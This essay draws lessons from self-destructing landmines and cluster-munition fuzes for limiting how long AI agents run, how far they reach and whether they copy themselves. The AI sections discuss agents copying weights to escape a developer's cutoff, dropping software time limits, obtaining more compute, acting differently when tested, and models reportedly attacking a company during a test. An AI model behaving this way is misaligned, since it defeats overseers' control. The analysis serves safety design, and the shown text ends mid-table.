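# Self-limiting design in weapons and what it suggests for bounded AI agents

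## How a weapon or an AI agent can be built to limit itself

A self-limiting weapon is one whose harmful effects end, or stay in one place, without anyone having to clear them up. The best-known examples are landmines that self-destruct after a set time. Some cluster munitions carry a back-up fuze for charges that fail to go off on landing, and some weapons programmes preferred chemical agents that disperse, or biological agents that do not pass between people. AI agents pose a similar design problem. These are AI models connected to tools so that they can act over many steps with little supervision, and they too can keep working after their purpose has passed, or in places where nobody meant them to be.

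Such a limit is meant to prevent casualties like two in Iran in 2026, both caused by mines left from the Iran–Iraq war of 1980–1988. On 10 February, one killed a 13-year-old child in Dehloran County, near the Iraqi border (human rights organisation Hengaw, *13-year-old child killed by landmine explosion in Dehloran*, 2026). On 31 August, another seriously injured someone helping to put out a wildfire in Paveh County (Hengaw, *Civilian seriously injured in landmine explosion while fighting wildfire in Paveh*, 2026). Mines Action Canada's *New Infographic Reveals Impact of Antipersonnel Landmines on the People of Iran* gives 648 known landmine casualties in the country in data for 2013–2025, though newer mines along the borders probably caused some of them.

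In late March, between those two explosions, photographs from a village near Shiraz appeared to show American BLU-91/B anti-tank mines, which are scattered by aircraft. Altman, Trevithick and Rogoway (2026) write in *Is The U.S. Dropping Mines To Stop Iranian Missile Launchers?* that this type is preset to self-destruct after four hours, 48 hours or 15 days, though the mechanism does not always work. They could not verify where the mines came from, and US Central Command declined to say whether it was using them. A mine of this type that worked as designed would have destroyed itself by the middle of April, whereas the Dehloran mine stayed lethal for more than 37 years after its war ended.

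Some of the design principles behind the short-lived mine and other self-limiting weapons might also limit how long an AI agent runs, where it can go and whether it can copy itself. The diplomats and campaigners who argued about mines were not writing about software, so applying these principles to AI agents is an analogy, and it can fail wherever weapons and agents differ.

### Persistence, spread and self-replication

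Persistence is how long a weapon stays dangerous, or an AI agent keeps running, after its purpose has passed. *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (Associated Press, via ABC News, 2026) reports that mines and unexploded ordnance killed or injured 6,929 people in 2025, about 84% of them civilians. Persistence doesn't explain all of these casualties, since Myanmar, which had the most, is still at war. Syria is a clearer example, because casualties there rose by more than half, to 1,602, as civilians went home after the Assad government fell.

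The United States' *Information on Technical Measures Related to AV Mines* (2002), a paper for government experts discussing anti-vehicle mines in Geneva, proposes measuring persistence in mine-years, where one mine-year is one mine active for one year. It argues that the number of mines laid is a poor measure of the danger to civilians, because the hazard grows in proportion to the time each mine stays active. A mine that stays active for forty years adds 40 mine-years. A mine that lasts fifteen days adds about 0.04, so nearly a thousand of them would match the single forty-year mine.

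The second hazard is spread, which mine-years do not measure. Spread means movement of the effect, or of the agent, beyond the place it was meant for. The BLU-91/B belongs to a system called Gator, whose average minefield measures 650 by 200 metres, or 13 hectares, according to a US Army report cited in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iran images appear to show land mines scattered by U.S. forces* (2026). The mines near Shiraz lay in a residential area, about three miles from one of several missile sites, and Iranian state media reported deaths. A timer does not limit spread, and it adds another danger. Richard Weir of Human Rights Watch told CBS News, for its story *U.S. appears to drop anti-tank mines in Iranian village near Shiraz*, that such a mine could go off on its own beside someone who did not know it was there.

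Human Rights Watch's *Self-Destructing Mines Still Pose Significant Risks for Civilians* (2004) went further, arguing that short-lived mines could in some ways endanger civilians more because armies scatter them in large numbers and at random. Measured in mine-years, armies would have to lay vastly more mines to offset the shorter life. But this measure treats every active mine as equally dangerous. The objection is strongest for the first two weeks, when a mine in a village is plainly more dangerous than one on an empty hillside.

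Self-replication, the third hazard, means making working copies of oneself that can make further copies. Contagious pathogens and computer worms do this, but mines do not. A limit on persistence does not contain self-replication. Suppose each copy of a program stops after one day but makes two new copies first. After ten days 1,024 copies are running, even though every timer has worked. A limit on spread isn't enough either, because the copies could all accumulate inside the permitted area.

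None of these limits addresses how a weapon or agent behaves while it is active. In *Measured in decades*, the International Committee of the Red Cross objects that an anti-personnel mine goes off under whoever steps on it, so nobody can control who gets hurt, however short the mine's life. Likewise, limiting how long an agent runs does not affect whether it acts well during that time.

### Active and passive limiters

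A limiter is any built-in feature meant to end or confine a weapon's effect or an agent's activity. An active limiter must do something to work, while a passive limiter works because something the weapon needs runs out.

In 2002, the United States used household objects to explain the difference between self-destruction and self-deactivation in mines. Self-destruction works like an alarm clock, with a mechanism that blows up the mine at a pre-set time. Self-deactivation works like a flashlight, because a mine that needs its battery stops working once the battery drains. A microwave oven illustrated a third design, in which a timer disables the fuze without an explosion. Self-destruction has more precise timing, but the United States described self-deactivation in its slides as "very reliable even with weak quality control".

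The two mechanisms differ in what happens when they break. A broken timer is like a broken alarm clock: it never goes off, so the mine stays lethal. A mine that needs a battery is like a flashlight and goes dead when the battery fails. The US delegation therefore did not want to rely on timers alone. Even if they worked 99.9999% of the time, a catastrophic failure remained possible. The slides give no explanation, but the figure probably describes scattered individual faults, while one manufacturing error could disable the timers in a whole batch and leave all of those mines lethal. A similar error in the batteries would only leave the mines dead.

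The delegation said passive limits also have drawbacks. The mine stays dangerous for longer and remains in the ground afterwards, and a commander cannot know which day troops will be able to cross. The United States therefore recommended fitting both a timer to destroy the mine and a limited-life battery to disable it if the timer fails. It estimated that this would add less than $20 per mine in a new design. International law already requires both for anti-personnel mines delivered from a distance.

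The delegation was arguing for a proposal when it claimed on one slide that "SDA always works" (SDA is self-deactivation). The ICRC warns that weather, soil movement and damage can leave such mines active for longer than intended, but it gives no failure rates for these mechanisms and does not distinguish the timer from the battery. The physical case for the battery looks strong to the extent that the hazard depends on a resource that runs out and nothing replenishes that resource. A mine with a purely mechanical fuze fails the first condition because it needs no battery, which is one reason old mines can stay lethal for decades. Mines easily meet the second condition, but it is the harder of the two for an AI agent to meet.

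### Fail-safe design

Engineers call a design fail-safe if a breakdown leaves it in its harmless state. It may still break, even often.

The railway air brake is the classic example. Air pressure in a pipe along the train holds the brakes off. If the pipe leaks or a coupling separates, the pressure drops and every car brakes. Nobody has to notice the fault or send a signal, because the train needs an unbroken supply of pressure to keep moving. A dead man's switch on a locomotive applies the same logic to the driver, because the train runs only while someone holds the switch in position.

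Fail-safe means safe against a particular failure. In a train's air brake, each car brakes with compressed air from its own tank when the pipe pressure drops, so a car with an empty tank has no such protection. Fail-safe and passive are separate ideas, although they often go together. In a paper on safety terms for nuclear plants, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) lists "active component", "passive component" and "fail-safe" as separate entries. The air brake fails safe against a broken pipe, but it has to move a piston to stop the train, so it isn't passive like the mine battery, which doesn't have to do anything.

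A fail-safe design also needs a harmless state to fall into. A train can usually stop where it is, but an aircraft in flight cannot switch off its engines, so its builders rely on spare engines instead. For most AI agents, the harmless state is presumably to stop, but an agent that stops halfway through moving a company's records between two databases may leave both in disorder.

### What an AI agent is made of

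*SIA* (2026), a research paper on self-improving AI, divides an agent into a language model with its weights and a surrounding layer of fixed text and code, known as the scaffold or harness. This layer includes the system prompt (text placed before every call to the model) and the code that carries out the model's tool requests. For designing limits, it helps to sort an agent's parts instead by whether they run out.

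| Ingredient | What it is | Does it run out on its own? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The file of numbers that makes up the trained model | No |
| Computing power | The processors that run the model, often rented | Yes, if the allotment or the money ends |
| Credentials | Passwords, keys and tokens that open other systems to the agent | Only if the issuer set an end date |
| Instructions | The system prompt, the user's request and the code of the harness | No |

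*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) describes how the parts of an agent work together when a user asks it to put next week's weather forecast into a spreadsheet. The program that runs the agent sends the model descriptions of the weather and spreadsheet tools, along with stored facts such as the user's location. The model returns structured text that names a tool and its inputs. The program reads that text, runs the tool, adds the output to the list of messages and moves to the next step.

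The model only produces text, and ordinary code uses that text to operate on the spreadsheet. Between steps, the agent is just a set of files and a list of messages, and nothing further happens unless the program calls the model again. Each step uses computing power, as the flashlight uses its battery. Unlike a battery, though, a data centre normally keeps supplying power until someone cuts it off, and bills for it later.

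For an agent, persistence means the program keeps calling the model after the task is finished or after everyone has forgotten about it. How long this can last depends on computing power. Spread means the agent acts on systems outside its assignment, which depends mostly on its credentials and network connections. Limiting one does not limit the other. An agent restricted to one hour can still act on many systems in that time if its password gives it wide access, and an agent confined to a single machine can still run there for years.

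*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a technical report on the risks of advanced models, defines self-replication as deploying a complete working replica on other machines without human supervision. The replica has to include the weights, the application code and the software environment in which they run. Experiments are needed to show how far agents can do this, but the need for weights already suggests one way to limit them. Many agents use a model that stays on its developer's computers. If such an agent copied its harness and credentials to another machine, the copy would still have to call the developer's model at every step, so the developer could cut it off. The developer can't do this if the agent obtains the weights or runs on an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download.

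An agent's hazards also interact, so a single failure to prevent self-replication can undo a working limit on persistence. If the agent's time limit sits in its harness, a copy made without that part of the harness has no time limit. A mine's hazards don't interact this way, since its timer works equally well whether the mine lands in a field or in a village.

### A mine does not plan, and software is cheap to copy

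A BLU-91/B does little more than respond to the magnetic signature of a large vehicle, and it cannot look for another battery when its own is running down. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* relays that report's description of AI agents as able to plan, reason and use tools to accomplish real-world tasks. A limiter that would stop an agent before it finishes its task is an obstacle to that task, and the agent might work around it as it would a missing file, without anything like a wish to survive. Agents have already left the area set for them. *AI's alarming new skill* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI attributed a July 2026 cyberattack on the company Hugging Face to models it was testing on a hacking challenge.

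This weakens the flashlight comparison, whose second condition is that nothing may top up the supply. An agent that can spend money or create accounts may be able to obtain more computing power. This also makes test results harder to apply outside the test. An army can lay thousands of mines on a proving ground and count how many are still live afterwards, and the count will hold elsewhere to the extent that the soil, weather and handling are similar. An agent, however, could act differently if it detected signs of a test.

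The other difference is that someone has to manufacture and deliver each mine, so the number in the field never exceeds the number that factories made. Each mine contains its own limiter, and removing or reversing it takes skill and parts. The United States noted in 2002 that once a timer has disabled a mine's fuze, an enemy or a civilian cannot readily make the mine work again, because that generally takes a new, factory-made fuze. Mines also age, with a typical shelf life of about 30 years in storage.

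An AI model's weights do not age, and a copy works as well as the original. Once someone has the file, making another copy takes little more than storage and transfer time. Whoever makes the copy can also leave out a limiter written in software, since it is only a few lines of code. But each copy needs processors and electricity for as long as it runs, and these are physical, costly, and controlled by an owner who can switch them off. That supply of computing power and electricity is the most likely equivalent of a weapon's battery, if an AI agent has one.

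## Landmines that destroy or deactivate themselves

American scatterable mines, which aircraft drop or artillery fires, have both an active and a passive limiter. A timer is set to destroy the mine within 15 days at most, and if it fails, the battery should run down within 120 days. GAO's *Military Operations* (2002), a study of mines in the 1991 Gulf War by the audit office of the US Congress, reports that the Pentagon put the timer's reliability at 99.99% and the battery's at better than 99.999%. After that war, a clearance company in Kuwait reported far more leftover mines than seemed consistent with those figures, and GAO and the Pentagon never agreed on the reason.

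A 1998 Army field manual describes how such a mine works. After landing, the mine stays inactive long enough for whoever delivered it to get clear, then tests its own circuits and arms. About 0.5% of mines fail this test and blow up immediately. The others stay active until something sets them off or their timers run out. The timers run early to allow for error, so a mine with a four-hour setting can explode after three hours and 12 minutes, and one with a 15-day setting can explode as early as the twelfth day. The self-test makes the mine fail-safe against circuit faults that are present when it arms, but not against faults that develop later.

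In 2002, the US delegation argued for fitting mines with both limiters, partly for mechanical reasons and partly because international law requires only that the timer work 90% of the time. A timer alone would leave one mine in ten active.

### The treaty standard

The legal standard comes from the *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines, Booby-Traps* (1996), usually called Amended Protocol II, which belongs to a United Nations convention on conventional weapons. It sets two limits for anti-personnel mines that aircraft, artillery or rockets deliver from a distance:

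- No more than 10% of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days.
- Each mine must also have a self-deactivating back-up, so that no more than one activated mine in a thousand still works as a mine after 120 days.

Together these limits imply how good the back-up has to be. A mine still works on day 120 only if its timer failed and its battery has not yet died. With timers failing as often as the rule allows, the sum is:

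0.10 × (chance that the battery still works, given that the timer failed) = 0.001

The unknown chance is 0.01, so the battery must be dead in 99% of the mines whose timers failed. If timer and battery failures are independent, a battery that dies on time in 99% of all mines is enough.

Having both a timer and a battery that runs down may not be enough if the two tend to fail in the same mines. Suppose that batteries outlast the 120 days in 1% of mines, and half of those mines have a broken timer. Five mines in a thousand would then still work, five times the limit, even though the timers and the batteries would each look acceptable in separate tests. Extreme cold might have this effect if it stopped timers and slowed the drain on batteries.

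The protocol's numerical limits apply only to *activated* anti-personnel mines, which matters for what happened in Kuwait and Iran. A mine that breaks on landing and never arms does not count as a failure. For anti-vehicle mines delivered from a distance, such as the BLU-91/B, the protocol requires an effective timer and a self-deactivating back-up "to the extent feasible", with no percentages. Gator dispensers usually contain both types, so the numerical limits cover only some of the mines in a dispenser.

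The protocol also prohibits states from using a self-deactivating mine if its anti-handling device can keep working after the mine has deactivated. Some mines have this second trigger, which goes off when somebody tampers with the mine. If the trigger had its own power source, it could remain dangerous after the main fuze was dead.

### The hazard in mine-years

The US delegation claimed that mines meeting the standard would reduce the risk to civilians by 99.6%, measured in mine-years. Its slides do not show the calculation, but arithmetic gives the same result. If 1,000 mines only just meet the standard and all stay active for the full 30 days, they produce 1,000 × 30/365, or about 82 mine-years. A hundred of them then last until day 120 and add 100 × 90/365, or about 25, for a total of about 107 mine-years. Without any limiter, the same 1,000 mines would produce 30,000 mine-years if each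 stayed active for 30 years.

The 30-year figure is an assumption, because the delegation did not say how long an ordinary mine stays active. If ordinary mines lasted only ten years, the reduction would be slightly smaller, at 98.9%.

The total of 107 mine-years also leaves out the one mine in a thousand that may still work after day 120. If that mine stays active for the rest of the 30 years, it adds almost 30 mine-years, more than the hundred late mines combined. This raises the total to about 137 and lowers the reduction to 99.5%.

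The same assumptions show how much each limiter contributes:

| Limiter | Mine-years from 1,000 mines over 30 years |
|---|---|
| None | 30,000 |
| Timer only, 90% reliable | About 3,070 |
| Battery only, 99% reliable | About 625 |
| Both, just meeting the standard | About 137 |

With a timer alone, nearly all the hazard comes from the 100 mines whose timers fail, because each of them lasts for decades. The battery alone leaves less hazard because only ten mines are long-lived, even though every mine can stay active for four months. Over a long period, rare failures matter more than how long the mines are meant to stay active, so claims about failure rates need more scrutiny than claims about settings. American mines have shorter settings than the standard requires, and a thousand of them on the longest setting would produce at most 41 mine-years if every timer worked.

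### The leftover mines in Kuwait

American forces reported using 117,634 self-destructing mines in the Gulf War. At the claimed failure rate of one in 10,000, about 12 should have outlived their timers. Conventional Munitions Systems, an American company that Kuwait hired to clear one of seven sectors of the battlefield, reported 1,977 leftover American scatterable mines. To leave that many at the claimed rate, the United States would have needed to lay nearly 20 million mines, more than its worldwide stockpile of about 19 million. The company also reported many more submunition duds, which had no self-destruct mechanism.

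CMS had more than 500 trained people working on the clearance, about 150 of them retired US military bomb-disposal experts. Kuwait paid the company for the area it cleared, not the number of items it found, which removed one motive for inflating the count. The Pentagon's programme manager for mines visited the operation in 1992 and judged its techniques and record-keeping thorough and accurate.

Multiplying the 1,977 by seven would still be a mistake, because the CMS sector probably held more than its share. It surrounded Al Jaber airbase, where American aircraft had dropped concentrations of Gators, and the Marines had fired their artillery mines just to the north. But aircraft also scattered many Gators in Iraq around possible hiding places for Scud missile launchers, and GAO had no count of what remained there.

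According to the Army's own field manual, two to five per cent of American scatterable mines "fail to self-destruct as intended", which would be between about 2,350 and 5,900 of the mines used in the war. That range fits the CMS count much better than the 99.99% figure does. To allow for late explosions, bomb-disposal teams are also instructed to wait 22 days before dealing with leftover Gators. This is the longest setting, 15 days, plus a 50% safety margin.

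### The Pentagon's explanation and GAO's answers

In a September 2002 letter responding to GAO's draft, the Department of Defense called the CMS data questionable. It said CMS had misidentified ordnance and confused the names of mine systems. Its best example was the Remote Anti-Armor Mine (RAAM), an artillery-delivered anti-tank mine. CMS reported 746 RAAM duds, but the Marines had fired only 432 RAAMs.

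This is a serious objection, and GAO left the discrepancy unresolved. Other parts of the count also look odd. CMS reported 185 duds of the artillery-delivered anti-personnel mine, which is 43% of all those fired in the war. Every Gator dispenser holds at least three anti-tank mines for each anti-personnel mine, yet CMS reported 841 anti-personnel Gator duds and only 205 anti-tank ones. A modest difference in how often the two types fail could not produce that ratio. Even if every artillery mine on the list was an error, 1,046 Gator duds remain, about 90 times the expected number.

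The US delegation in Geneva had given a different explanation two months earlier. It accepted that clearance teams had found about 1% of the mines, but said these had broken or never activated. It also said that no mine had worked after its self-destruct time, none had exploded late, and there were no known civilian or friendly casualties. The delegation put the number of mines used at 165,030, about 47,000 more than the armed services reported to GAO. Neither document explains the difference, but the higher total would raise the expected number of failures only from 12 to 17.

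GAO's evidence supports the delegation's explanation more than GAO acknowledged. In tests of the Gator, 99% of the mines survived hitting the ground. Of these, 97% of the anti-tank mines and 95% of the anti-personnel mines armed. At these rates, about 1,200 of the 116,770 Gators used in the war would have broken on landing, and another 4,000 would have been intact but unarmed. A thousand or so in one heavily mined sector is consistent with those totals. The same arming failures might account for most of the field manual's two to five per cent.

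Most of the 1,977 were therefore probably mines that never armed, plus some items of other kinds. Such mines are not evidence against the timer being 99.99% reliable, and they do not count under the treaty standard. GAO compared a failure rate for armed mines with a count of everything left on the ground.

The delegation's next claim, that "non-activated mines are harmless", is harder to accept. Former CMS staff told GAO that they had treated the leftover mines as hazardous. Some described what they thought were Gators exploding more than a year after the war, though nothing had disturbed them, and suspected that the desert heat was the cause. Every battery should have been dead for months by then, so if they had identified the mines correctly, a mine without power could still explode, because the explosive stays inside it. In one of the Gator tests, an anti-tank mine did not explode when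 triggered, but then activated when somebody picked it up and shook it.

A harmless mine looks the same as a live one from a few metres away. The US paper acknowledges that clearance teams may still have to remove mines whose timers disable the fuze without an explosion, and treat them as hazardous. Mine-years do not include this burden. A field with a hundred harmless mines counts as zero mine-years, but a farmer who doesn't know they are harmless can't risk ploughing it.

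GAO had several other answers to the Pentagon. The Pentagon had offered no data of its own to replace the CMS count. The Army had used the same CMS data in a 1996 study of unexploded ordnance, and the Pentagon relied on that study in a report to Congress in 2000. After the war, tests had also found reliability problems in eight self-destructing mine systems:

- An Army study in 2000 gave dud rates of over 7% for RAAM mines with short settings and over 10% for those with long settings.
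- The Army suspended one production lot of the artillery-delivered anti-personnel mine after it failed a test.
- In a test of the Volcano, a system that scatters mines from trucks and helicopters, 66 of 564 mines failed. Of these, 24 had never armed, six exploded early, one exploded late and one was a hazardous dud, meaning that it could still explode.
- A small multipurpose munition called SLAM did not self-destruct at the selected time, and the Army warned soldiers never to approach one that had been armed.

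Only some of these results bear on the disputed claim. The RAAM figures do not separate mines that never armed from armed mines that stayed live, and a mine that explodes early endangers the side laying it but leaves no lasting danger. The hazardous Volcano dud and the SLAM failures are more relevant, but a single hazardous dud among 564 mines is weak evidence about the rate. If the true rate were one in 10,000, a test of 564 mines would still include at least one hazardous dud about 5% of the time.

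GAO and the Pentagon also disagreed about casualties. The armed services attributed no American deaths or injuries to American mines. GAO pointed out that 142 casualties came from mines or other ordnance of unknown or uncertain type, some of which might have been American mines. The Pentagon objected that there was no evidence for this. GAO agreed that nobody could know whether American mines had caused any of these casualties, because the records used "mine" and "cluster munition" interchangeably, sometimes for the same incident.

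Some of the danger in 1991 came from missing records rather than unreliable timers. According to an Army report written after the war, the Air Force flew more than 35 Gator missions without reporting or recording them, and ground units then moved through minefields they did not know existed. A 15-day setting helps only people who know where and when the mines fell. Amended Protocol II now prohibits remotely delivered mines unless the user records their estimated location, number and type, the time of laying and the self-destruct period. It also requires effective advance warning to civilians unless circumstances do not permit it.

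### What 66,258 tests without a failure can prove

The Pentagon's best evidence that the timers worked came from proving-ground tests. The US delegation said that testers had tried 66,258 mines (35,093 anti-personnel and 31,165 anti-vehicle) "under full range of conditions" and found none still live after 15 days.

A perfect record doesn't prove a failure rate of zero, because a rare fault might simply not have turned up yet. It does set an upper limit. If each mine independently has a chance *p* of staying live, the chance of seeing no live mine in 66,258 trials is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself 66,258 times. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of *p* for which this chance falls to 5%:

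(1 − *p*)^66,258 = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/66,258 ≈ 1 in 22,000

If the failure rate were higher than this, more than 95% of such test programmes would have produced at least one live mine. The tests therefore comfortably support the 99.99% claim, at least for mines that armed and under proving-ground conditions. At this limit, about five of the 117,634 Gulf War mines would have remained live.

Claims of higher reliability need many more trials to support them. In *Landmine Policy*, the Pentagon's 2020 statement announcing a new mine policy, Mercado put the chance of an American mine still being active after its set period at 6 in 1 million. In 2002, the delegation had claimed that the timer alone was 99.9999% reliable, or one failure in a million, which is a hundredth of the failure rate in the Pentagon figure that GAO published that year.

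| Failure rate | Where the figure comes from | Trials without a failure needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 after 120 days | The treaty standard | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 for the timer | Pentagon figure in GAO | About 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 for the battery | Pentagon figure in GAO | About 300,000 |
| 6 in 1 million for the mine | Mercado | About 500,000 |
| 1 in 1 million for the timer | United States | About 3 million |

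The failure rate of 6 in 1 million may be right, but 66,258 trials are too few to establish it. If the true rate were 1 in 50,000, more than three times as high, that many trials would still produce no failures about a quarter of the time. The Pentagon may have had more tests by 2020, or it may have calculated the figure from the reliability of components, but its statement doesn't explain how it got the figure. Multiplying the failure rates it gave GAO in 2002 would produce one in a billion or less, not 6 in 1 million, if timers and batteries failed independently.

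For anti-vehicle mines alone, the 31,165 trials give an upper limit on the failure rate of about 1 in 10,400, just enough to support 99.99%. The trials provide even less evidence about the battery. GAO reported that the Pentagon based both of its reliability figures on these tests, but if every timer had destroyed its mine by day 15, no mine was left for the battery to disable on day 120. Testing the back-up would require mines with the timer switched off, and GAO mentions no such trials. The physical argument for the battery does not depend on the number of trials.

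The calculation also assumes that failures are independent, which isn't true if a manufacturing error affects every mine in a lot. Suppose that the 66,258 mines came from 100 lots and that timers fail only when an entire lot is faulty. The tests would then amount to only 100 trials and could rule out only a lot failure rate above about 3%. The Army's suspension of one lot of artillery mines suggests that this can happen. Delivery can also link failures, because a single Air Force dispenser holds 94 mines, and seven dispensers failed in 58 Gator tests.

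The trials also cannot show how the mines perform in conditions they did not cover. Army manuals warn that self-destructing mines are less reliable on sand, vegetation, slopes, snow and hard surfaces. In the Gulf, Marines found that blowing sand buried mines that had landed on the surface. The Pentagon gave GAO no records of prewar reliability tests for the three types of mine it had used there. The trials ran from about 1988 to 2002, so some may have involved newer mines than those used in Kuwait.

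### The Gator mines near Shiraz

The mines found near Shiraz in March 2026 seem to be the first Gators used by American forces since 1991, apart from unconfirmed reports of their use in Afghanistan in 2001. Four munitions experts who examined images of the mines for the Washington Post identified them as BLU-91/B anti-tank mines, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. The Open Source Munitions Portal (2026), an online archive of munition photographs, notes that one mine still had parts of a square adaptor attached, which indicates that it came from an air-dropped cluster bomb rather than a vehicle-mounted dispenser.

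The location is also fairly certain. The investigative group Bellingcat matched video of at least three mines to the village of Kafari, about two kilometres from the reported entrance to an underground missile base. Mine Action Review's *Clearing Cluster Munition Remnants 2026* (2026), which summarises that work, dates the apparent drop to the night of 25–26 March.

Responsibility is less certain, although the evidence points to the United States. It is the only party to the war known to have Gators, and Bellingcat found no record of a transfer to Israel. Altman and colleagues thought it unlikely but possible that Iran had obtained some, or had made dummies and placed them there for propaganda. The Aviationist's *U.S. F-16 Shown with Mine-Dispensing Cluster Bombs* (2026) reported in early April that American aircraft were carrying this kind of weapon, but that does not link any particular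 aircraft to Kafari.

The Pentagon has neither confirmed nor denied using Gators in Iran, and had not answered Bellingcat before its report came out. On 3 April, Human Rights Watch asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth 13 questions in *US use of air-dropped landmine systems in Iran* (2026), including whether and where the United States had used Gators, what it had done about the risk of munition failure and whether it had warned civilians. Human Rights Watch requested a response by 17 April, but no reply appears to be public.

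Gator dispensers normally carry anti-personnel mines as well, but nobody has reported seeing any. Common Dreams quotes Amael Kotlarski of the defence intelligence company Janes as saying that they may not have been found yet. The dispensers might also have held only anti-tank mines, a version that the United States has at least tested. This matters because the one-in-ten and one-in-a-thousand limits cover only anti-personnel mines.

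Accounts of the deaths vary. One Iranian state news agency reported at least one person killed and others injured. CBS News relayed a state television report of several deaths and a warning that some of the devices had exploded after people handled them. Dimitri Lascaris, a Canadian journalist who visited the village with Iranian government representatives, photographed a blood stain where witnesses said a 31-year-old father had died. No independent investigation has confirmed how many people died.

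All of these reports date from the first day or so after the apparent drop. A mine set to self-destruct after 48 hours or 15 days would still have been active then even if its timer was working, so the deaths are not evidence that the mechanism failed. The photographs don't show whether it failed, because an intact mine may have a timer that is still running, may have a broken timer or may never have armed.

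No public finding since then appears to show whether the mines destroyed themselves. Mine Action Review, whose sources run to late May, still calls the American attack "alleged", lists the size of the affected area as unknown and reports nothing about the timers. Any mine from that night should have exploded by about 10 April, and any that did not should have had a dead battery by 24 July. A broken or unarmed mine could still be lying in Kafari. If American aircraft did drop the mines, Amended Protocol II obliged the United States to record their number, when they fell and their timer settings. Finding out whether they exploded on time would take a survey on the ground.

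## Self-destruct fuzes in cluster munitions

A cluster munition is a shell, rocket or bomb that opens in the air and scatters submunitions, small explosive charges meant to go off when they land. Those that don't are called duds, and they can stay dangerous for decades. On 5 April 2007, nearly eight months after the war between Israel and Hezbollah ended, a dud killed a woman working in her garden in the Lebanese village of Aynata. It was an M85, a type with a self-destruct fuze that should have blown it up within seconds of landing.

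A self-destruct fuze is meant to detonate a submunition whose main fuze has failed. Most are active limiters, which means a small charge has to burn for a set time and then trigger the explosion. The back-up battery in American scatterable mines, by contrast, disables the mine by running down. If the self-destruct fuze also fails, the submunition stays hazardous, because its main fuze is mechanical and needs no battery.

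### Why submunitions fail

For safety, a submunition arms itself only after it leaves its carrier. Many duds never arm. King, Dullum and Østern (2007), in *M85*, found that submunitions damage one another as they leave the shell, collide in the air or get hit by fragments from one that explodes early. Those that do arm still need a hard enough impact to explode, and mud, snow or branches may cushion the fall. Age and poor storage cause more failures.

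The 1991 Gulf War showed how much ground and storage matter. The Pentagon had previously reported that 2–4% of submunitions would fail. GAO collected later estimates from military documents:

| Submunitions | Estimated dud rate |
|---|---|
| All types, in an Army study of unexploded ordnance | 8% |
| Some Army types, where the 24th Infantry Division operated | At least 15–20% |
| Air Force types in one area, with soft sand | 40% |

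The two local figures are rough estimates by bomb-disposal personnel, who could not see duds covered by sand. The submunitions also had problems unrelated to sand. Tests in 1990 had already found two production lots of artillery submunitions with more than 40% duds, and over half of the 133 lots of rocket submunitions in the inventory had dud rates above the Army's 5% goal.

One testing document suggested compensating for a high dud rate by firing more submunitions. To get 1,000 explosions, an army has to fire about 1,030 submunitions at a 3% dud rate, leaving about 30 duds, or about 1,670 at a 40% rate, leaving about 670. American troops then had to cross ground where duds had landed, and GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1993) reported that American submunitions had killed at least 25 US military personnel.

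### Failures that the back-up cannot rescue

Israel Military Industries (IMI), then a state-owned company, developed the M85 to deal with the high failure rates of American submunitions. According to Human Rights Watch's *Israel and Cluster Munitions*, IMI reported having made more than 60 million M85s by 2002. Many military experts considered it one of the most reliable submunitions in the world.

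Its back-up handles a soft landing well in principle, because it doesn't depend on the force of the impact. But it can work only if the submunition has armed. King and colleagues counted at least 20 things that can go wrong before arming is complete, any of which disables both fuzes. If the shell hits the ground unopened, or opens too low, many of its submunitions may not have had time to arm. The back-up also relies on the same detonator as the main fuze, so a faulty detonator disables both.

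The dud rate therefore has two parts:

dud rate = share that never arm + (share that arm but fail on impact × chance that the back-up fails too)

Improving the back-up reduces only the second part. By analogy, a second time limit on an AI agent would add little protection if it ran in the same program as the first and one crash could disable both.

### The Norwegian test firings

Before 2007, manufacturers and several governments claimed that the M85 failed less than 1% of the time. The British Army, which fired 102,802 of them in Iraq in 2003, assumed a rate of 0.74%. That figure came from acceptance tests of 60 shells, in which 22 of 2,940 submunitions failed. But in a larger British test in Norway in 2005, 197 of 8,575 submunitions failed, or 2.3%. In April 2007 a defence minister told Parliament that the average over all firings was about 2% (BATTLESPACE Updates, *Parliamentary Questions*,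 2007).

Colin King, Ove Dullum and Grethe Østern published the M85 study that December. King was a former British Army bomb-disposal officer, Dullum was chief scientist at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, and Østern advised Norwegian People's Aid, a mine-clearance organisation that wanted cluster munitions banned. Norway's foreign ministry paid for the work. Norway was leading the talks on a ban, but it also stockpiled M85s and had told other governments in 2004 that it would accept a dud rate of no more than 1% on any terrain.

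The study drew on 2006 tests in which the Norwegian military fired 9,408 M85s at flat, hard gravel. Instruments showed which fuze had caused each explosion. There were 104 duds, a rate of 1.11%. The main fuze set off 9,278 submunitions and the back-up set off only 26. Nine of the duds had armed, which means both fuzes had failed, and the other 95 had not armed properly.

More than 9,000 firings had tested the back-up only 35 times. It worked in 26 of those cases, or 74%, though with so few trials the true rate could be from about 55% to 90%. Earlier Norwegian tests had found a rate of 70–80%, while the manufacturer's trials had indicated 97%.

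The main fuze nearly always works on hard ground such as gravel, so the back-up was rarely needed, and a weak one adds few duds to the total. Without any back-up, the Norwegian tests would have produced 130 duds (1.38%) instead of 104. A perfect back-up would still have left the 95 submunitions that never armed (1.01%). Some governments wanted the new treaty to exempt submunitions with a dud rate below 1%. On this evidence, the M85 would have narrowly missed that limit even with a flawless self-destruct fuze.

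### The count in south Lebanon

Israel used the M85 in south Lebanon in 2006 and did not release data on where its shells had fallen. King and colleagues worked out the failure rate from the remains at strike sites. Each shell had carried 49 submunitions and left behind an empty casing and other large parts, so they could count the shells at a site and multiply by 49 to get the number of submunitions. They then searched the surface and the soil to count the duds.

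The researchers confirmed 19 sites with the self-destructing M85 and examined six in detail. Three had clear enough evidence to calculate a rate:

| Site | Shells that opened normally | Submunitions | Duds | Dud rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East of Aytarun | At most 4 | 196 | 19 | At least 9.6% |
| South-east of Aytarun | 3 | 147 | 17 | 11.5% |
| Bafliyah | 1 | 49 | 6 | 12.2% |

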